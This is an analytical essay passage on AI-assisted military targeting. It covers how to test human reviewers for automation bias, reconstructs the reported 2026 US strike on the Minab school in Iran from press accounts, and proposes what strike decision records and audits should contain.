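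The analyst must then write a reason that other people can check. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy. Trials in which people answered before seeing the model's output suggest that the analyst should write down what the evidence shows before seeing the score. The analyst would still know that the model had flagged the house, unless the army mixed unflagged houses into the queue.

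Analysts in a hurry may paste the same sentence into every file, such as "Activity consistent with militant use", which would fit almost any occupied house. The form could require at least one fact specific to the house and a description of what would show the conclusion to be wrong. That would be difficult to write in 20 seconds, so the form would also make it obvious when analysts had too little time.

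A good screen is also no help if superiors ignore the reviewer's objection, as reportedly happened with warnings before the Minab strike.

### Testing the reviewers

Armed forces could find out how well review works by testing serving officers and analysts on old cases where investigators have since established the truth. Researchers would mix wrong recommendations with right ones and randomly assign reviewers to different screen designs. Reviewers would have 20 seconds, 14 minutes or two hours for each case. The researchers would count both the wrong targets approved and the right ones rejected, since a reviewer could avoid approving any wrong targets by rejecting everything. They should test each part of the screen separately, because a crowded screen takes longer to read. They should also run the test for several weeks to see whether people stop paying attention.

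*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study of tools for cybersecurity analysts, automatically logged each time a participant changed an initial judgement after reading an explanation. A targeting trial could use the same kind of log to show whether people corrected a mistake or abandoned a correct answer after reading an explanation.

Armies could keep testing reviewers during a war. Airport screeners sometimes see fake weapons in their X-ray images, which lets their supervisors measure how many they miss. An army could add false targets to the review queue in the same way, if it reliably removed them before they reached anyone who could order a strike. Auditors could also compare the model's error rate with the reviewers' rejection rate, which doesn't require false targets. If 10% of a model's proposed targets are wrong and reviewers reject only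 1% of all proposed targets, they are catching at most one error in ten.

Investigators with security clearance would need Lavender's logs from the first weeks of the war, which might show how long analysts had each file open and which sources they consulted. Investigators would also have to assess a random sample of the people whom analysts approved as targets, using evidence that wasn't used in the original decision. If the logs showed long checks against several sources, the 20-second reviews were probably exceptions. If most files were open for less than a minute, the IDF would have to explain how analysts could have done the independent examination that its rules require.

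## Can a decision be reconstructed after a strike goes wrong?

Logs might settle the dispute over Lavender, but outsiders haven't seen them. The American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is a better test of whether anyone can reconstruct a decision, because officials reportedly understood the mistake within days. But the Pentagon does not appear to have published any findings, and the public still depends on satellite images, unnamed officials and a few guarded statements.

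### The strike and the dead

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, a school day there. According to a reconstruction by AP (2026), staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children. Many children were still waiting when the missiles struck. Airwars (2026) quotes a surviving teacher who put the first explosion at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. Other accounts mention a third missile.

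Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Its upper estimate is 168, the total Iranian state media gave soon after the strike, following lower early counts. In April the county prosecutor lowered the official figure to 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child. Some reports citing Iranian state media give at least 175 dead, and others give 168 children and 14 adults, perhaps because someone mistook the total death toll for the number of children. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites an early announcement of at least 110 dead schoolchildren, 66 boys and 54 girls, though those two figures add up to 120. Iran had shut down the internet, and at first nobody could identify about 40% of the bodies.

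### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* adds that the walls were blue and pink, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the school had been online for years. Anyone can check the physical changes to the site in commercial satellite images.

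The following account rests on unnamed sources. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst reportedly noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, says that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people entering changes by hand, and its automated replacement is years late.

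An unnamed US official gave AP a similar account of the analyst's discovery. But some of the reports may be less independent than they look. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times but mentions a reply that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) gave to Bloomberg, so the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg may have carried the same article.

Every site in the database has an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. For the school, this was probably the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, according to a Washington Post report republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. One of the Post's sources said the military had identified the building as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, and CNN's sources mentioned a naval base. So the public does not know what the entry contained.

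Three sources told CNN that senior officers had received warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The warnings were built into the software for developing targets. Two of the sources said that commanders ignored them for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, according to a later CNN report (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The warnings seem to have been about old data in general. None of these accounts describes a warning that identified the building as a school.

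Staff had other chances to catch the mistake. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that people usually review planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can have software compare new satellite pictures with old ones. That comparison could well have revealed the fence, but under this practice someone had to notice a problem first. The Decoder also describes an optional check on the intelligence behind a target, called vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted the school.

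A three-star commander usually approves such targets. Who approved this one is not publicly known.

### What officials have said under their own names

Officials have publicly confirmed almost none of this chain. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Defense Secretary Hegseth said in March that the Pentagon was investigating, and later said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". President Trump first suggested that Iran might have fired the missile. In June he said, "I don't think it was us", and in July he told Fox News it was possible that old intelligence or an American mistake had led to the strike.

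Central Command has reached and announced conclusions about 38 other sites, but has withheld its findings about the Minab site, which it appears to have hit. After the New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran, Cooper denied American involvement in every case except Minab. In a separate incident record, Airwars (2026) quotes him as saying that "the other 38 did not have a US munition nexus at all".

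### Whether AI was to blame

In March, officials mostly blamed people. Klare quotes a New York Times report in which officials called the strike "human error in wartime" and thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officers, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school.

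In September, Bloomberg published an account based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026) summarises the causes as outdated intelligence, late updates of satellite images and excessive trust in AI. Erfan (2026) gives a fuller summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, from a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. The headline names only AI, but the text lists it as one of three failures, alongside old intelligence and the cuts to civilian-protection staff.

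According to Erfan's summary, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the Maven Smart System cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

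The March and September accounts can both be true. People may have created the wrong entry and left it uncorrected, and others may then have assumed that software would catch it. This would be an error of omission, the kind of automation bias that the experiment with West Point cadets could not test. Just Security similarly suggests that software which took in the old label without checking it "may have laundered it" by making it look like the result of fresh analysis. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) also argues that AI can amplify failures it did not cause.

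The accounts still conflict on one point. CNN's sources say the targeting software warned that the data were old, while Bloomberg's say Maven failed to flag the problem. The sources may be describing different programs, or the alerts may have covered the whole list without mentioning anything wrong at this site. The alert log would probably show which explanation is right.

### An explanation within days, but no answer

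The reported failure at Minab was stale data. The database still labelled the school as a military site, although that label had stopped being correct. Nobody has reported that a model wrongly inferred the label from a pattern. A commander could have given a clear reason for the strike, that the building belonged to a naval base, and neither a causal model nor an explanation of a model's score would have corrected that reason. Minab is therefore weak evidence for critics of correlation and much better evidence for those who blame organisations.

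It still matters for correlation-based models because they learn from such records. If a model were trained on this database, it might learn from the entry that a walled building with a painted sports field is a naval facility.

One CNN source, quoted in The New Arab, said officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened: "It was obviously old info." Cohen's sources said the military had finished the first two stages of its standard damage assessment within a week, and that these indicated the United States was responsible. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts usually examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official told CNN that the internal investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

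Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the formal investigation would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. Central Command commissioned the investigation, and the Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside the command, who reportedly submitted the findings in April. Central Command then kept the report for further review. The US official explained the delay by saying the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That may justify more work, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not publish the dates and facts it had already established. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

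Less than a month after the Kabul strike of 2021, the Pentagon publicly accepted responsibility and explained what had happened, though it punished nobody. In the Minab case, officials seem to have traced the decision far back, but nobody has had to explain it to a body with the power to judge it.

In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release findings from a probe of a strike on a school in Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Office of Senator Kaine (2026) published a letter asking how analysts report doubts about a target, what happens next, and why the school stayed on the target list after a warning in 2019. The letter set a deadline of 14 August. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the armed services and intelligence committees, also said that Congress had not received enough information.

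Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the preliminary findings showed a violation of the laws of war and not a "blameless mistake". Just Security thought a war-crimes case unlikely without evidence that commanders "were specifically warned of the misclassification". If the reports of bypassed warnings are true, the criminal liability of the people who dismissed each alert could depend heavily on its exact wording.

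### Changes since the strike

The US military has changed its targeting process in response to the strike without publishing a report on it. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report from September. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

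These changes address the reported failure, since public sources showed the school clearly. But Maven still cannot correct the official database. If the software flags an old entry and nobody fixes it there, the same error can appear in the next plan or in another program. Analysts may also rely even more on Maven to find old data, which is part of what reportedly went wrong. The military has published no figures on how many outdated entries the new checks catch or how many correct ones they wrongly flag.

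### What a record should contain

A decision record has to let a stranger work out what people knew, what they did and why. For a strike on a fixed site, it should include the following:

- **Data lineage with dates.** The record should separate the date of a picture from the date someone uploaded it and the date someone last reviewed the site. At Minab, a "last reviewed" date might have looked reassuring, because staff reportedly reviewed the building several times. The record should also name the agency responsible for the entry.
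- **Model version and settings.** Investigators need the exact version of any model involved, its thresholds, any instructions given to a language model, and its output for this site. If no model played a part, the record should say so.
- **What the screen showed.** A stored copy should preserve the map, labels, scores and warnings as each person saw them, because the software may display something different a month later.
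- **Alternatives rejected.** These include other targets, weapons and times, as well as the option of waiting for a new picture.
- **Warnings dismissed.** The record should give each warning's exact wording, who dismissed it, when, and on what grounds.
- **The written reason.** Someone should state why this building is a military target and what would show that to be wrong.

A record with a single date for "the intelligence" can hide the fact that some of the data is older than the rest. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence was already there by then, and Bloomberg reportedly found a 2018 satellite image that showed playground markings. If these reports are right, the label was older than the imagery, and somebody might have corrected it by looking closely at pictures the military already had.

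Details about the model would also help answer whether AI played a part in the strike, the question that dominated public debate afterwards. Armed forces rarely disclose whether AI helped select a particular target. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes an investigation by The Independent and Airwars into the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. He is the first publicly known victim of an air strike in which officials acknowledged using AI-assisted targeting.

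The record also needs protection from later changes. One method uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If someone alters the file, its hash changes. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next. The army can send the latest hash to an outside body each day so that it cannot secretly recalculate the hashes to hide a change. These checks can show whether someone changed an entry, but not whether the entry was true or whether officers settled the matter by phone and never wrote it down.

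Finally, people outside the command that carried out the strike must be able to read the record. Marijan wants documentation from operators, commanders and legal advisers that supports independent review, "not just internal record keeping". *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent registry that would tie each AI system to an identifiable person or organisation legally responsible for it. The design is mainly for software agents that act by themselves, and the paper lists practical testing as an open question. Copies of the strike record could go to an inspector general and to the armed services committees in Congress. Sending copies to both would be safer, since the administration has reportedly fired inspectors general.

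### The Minab chain with a proper record

A record can prevent a mistake only if someone reads it, or software acts on it, before the strike. The table applies this test to the reported events at Minab.

| Reported link | What the record would contain | When it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Military label older than the fence | Dates of the label and the pictures; agency responsible | Before the strike, if planners had to compare the label with a recent picture |
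| Analyst's note from 2019 | Every note about the same coordinates, from all intelligence tools | Before the strike, but only if the tools were linked |
| Repeated reviews of the site | Which pictures each reviewer examined | Before the strike, if a later reviewer checked |
| Bypassed warnings | Wording, time, reason and the name of the person who dismissed them | Before the strike, if a second officer had to agree; otherwise only afterwards |
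| Maven's role | Version, settings and output for this site | Mostly afterwards |
| Approval | Who approved the target and what they saw | Only afterwards |

The analyst's note is the hardest case for reconstruction. It never reached the official database, so even a perfect log of that database would have omitted it, and investigators who read the whole log could have concluded that nobody had ever doubted the label. Data lineage must therefore cover information that was available elsewhere as well as the information that planners used. That requires getting old, separate systems to exchange data, which is harder than adding fields to a form.

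The bypassed warnings also suggest that showing dates on a screen will not be enough. At Minab, the software reportedly displayed a warning that the data were old, and commanders went ahead. Under a stricter rule, the software would block any strike on a fixed site until someone had compared a recent image with the one used to label the site. A senior officer could override the block, but would have to sign a statement of the reason, which would automatically go to someone outside the command.

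Such a rule would have been feasible for much of the first day's target list, because many of the targets were fixed sites and the United States chose when to start the war. If comparing two pictures took ten minutes, checking 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours, or one twelve-hour shift for 14 analysts. Some sites would need much longer, and cloud might hide others. The rule would be little help with a moving truck or a suspected courier.

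### Secrecy, cost and self-protection

Armed forces have good reasons to keep secret the parts of a record that could reveal what a satellite can see, which calls an agency can intercept, or what else is on the target list. But the most important facts about Minab would reveal little of this. Iran knows when it built the fence, and anyone can buy pictures of it. An unclassified summary could include the age of the label and the pictures, whether a model nominated the site, and a description of any warnings that doesn't name the tools. It might reveal that American databases are out of date, but newspapers have already reported that.

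Excessive secrecy can also make later strikes less safe. Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with people involved in the strike so that only a handful of officers could read them, although the interviews might have helped commanders who were still bombing Iran. The sources also suggested a political motive. In 2025 a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. This gives other officials a reason not to order a thorough review.

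Storing a record takes little work compared with writing a useful one. The software can save the screen, the model version and the time of each click automatically. But if writing the reason for each target takes five minutes, 1,000 targets a day would require about 83 hours of work, or seven people on twelve-hour shifts. Linking the old databases would take much more work, as the long delay in replacing the target database suggests. An army could start with the sites in its existing war plans, where it has the most time and the oldest data.

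Staff may also write records mainly to protect themselves. An officer who must explain every dismissed warning can write "risk accepted due to operational need" each time. Designers may add warnings to everything so they can later blame the user for ignoring one. An investigator would then learn almost nothing from a complete log, and the blame would fall on the last person to use the system. To prevent this, the record should also include the orders that set the pace and staffing, and the names of those who gave them.

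A good record can still protect people who acted carefully. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) treat traceability of responsibility as one of three parts of meaningful human control, alongside understanding and the ability to intervene. They argue that responsibility is easier to assign when people can prove that they met reasonable duties at the critical stage. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 could point to such proof because the note survived, even though it did no good.

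### What the rules require

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that systems should be "traceable". This means that the relevant staff should understand the technology and its development, and that methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. This would help an auditor examine a model, but the principle does not cover what the military must record about a strike. It is unclear how much force the principle still has in 2026. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 emphasised speed, and the office that oversees responsible AI was short of staff.

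Other American rules are more directly relevant to what went wrong at Minab. According to Just Security, targeting doctrine already requires current data and forbids officers from simply accepting an old label from a database. Yet the formal vetting process is reportedly optional. A record would help enforce the doctrine only if the software required someone to state what they had checked before it treated an entry as verified.

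NATO adopted "explainability and traceability" as a single principle in 2021 and kept it in its revised AI strategy in 2024. The principle calls for AI that people can appropriately understand and review, but leaves most of the detail to member states. Britain's 2022 policy has a principle of "understanding" but none called traceability. A British directive from 2024 turns the policy into duties for those who develop and use AI, and makes named senior officers responsible for it. In Australia, a 2021 report by defence scientists and other experts has traceability as one of its five main themes and includes the question of how the actions of AI are recorded. That is close to the right question, but the report was advisory.

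The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk civilian systems, such as those that decide whether someone can have a loan, to log events automatically once those duties apply. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not require logs from software used only to recommend bombing targets. National law and the law of armed conflict still apply to the bombing, but neither sets a common standard for such logs.

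Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), written for talks at the UN in Geneva that June, demands more than any of these policies. Human Rights Watch joins a campaign of over 300 groups in calling for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Before states lifted the moratorium, they would have to require predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability in all systems, and be open about how they use them. Human Rights Watch also wants common practices for audits and reviews after strikes, and ways for victims to obtain redress. It argues that an army that creates time pressure by choosing a faster method cannot use that pressure to excuse skipping precautions.

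A moratorium might not have saved the school, because people had applied the old label and a strike could have followed without AI, but it might have slowed the campaign enough for someone to check. Better logs cannot meet the demand for redress, because the families in Minab need an official body that will hear them and a government that will answer that body.

### Putting records to the test

The Pentagon could resolve much of the uncertainty about Minab by publishing a few documents: the building's database entry and its history, the 2019 note, the alert log, Maven's output for the site and the approval. If security prevents publication, cleared staff from both parties in Congress could read them and publish an agreed summary. These documents would show whether the warnings concerned this building, whether Maven ranked it as a target, and who decided to strike.

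Independent analysts could estimate how many entries in the target database are wrong by comparing a random sample of 300 with new overhead pictures. If they found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all entries had errors visible from above. An error rate of 1% would still mean about ten wrong sites among 1,000 targets.

Armies could test their records on past strikes. One team would get only the stored records and try to establish what people had known, who had decided and why. Another would interview everyone involved and search every database. If the first team regularly missed facts as important as the 2019 note, the records would be inadequate, however many entries they contained.

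Researchers could test separately whether records prevent mistakes. They could build a practice target list that includes former military sites now used as schools or clinics, and randomly assign teams to use the updated Maven with a dated warning, with a block that requires a new image, or with neither. They would count the wrong sites approved, the correct sites held back and the hours spent. The developers should not know the sites in advance, because they may have tuned the new checks to cases like Minab.

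Experiments of this kind cannot make a government answer for a strike. Congress could set a deadline, such as 90 days after a credible report of civilian deaths, for an unclassified account of what happened and who was responsible. It could then compare how many strikes led to a published explanation, a correction or a penalty before and after the deadline took effect.
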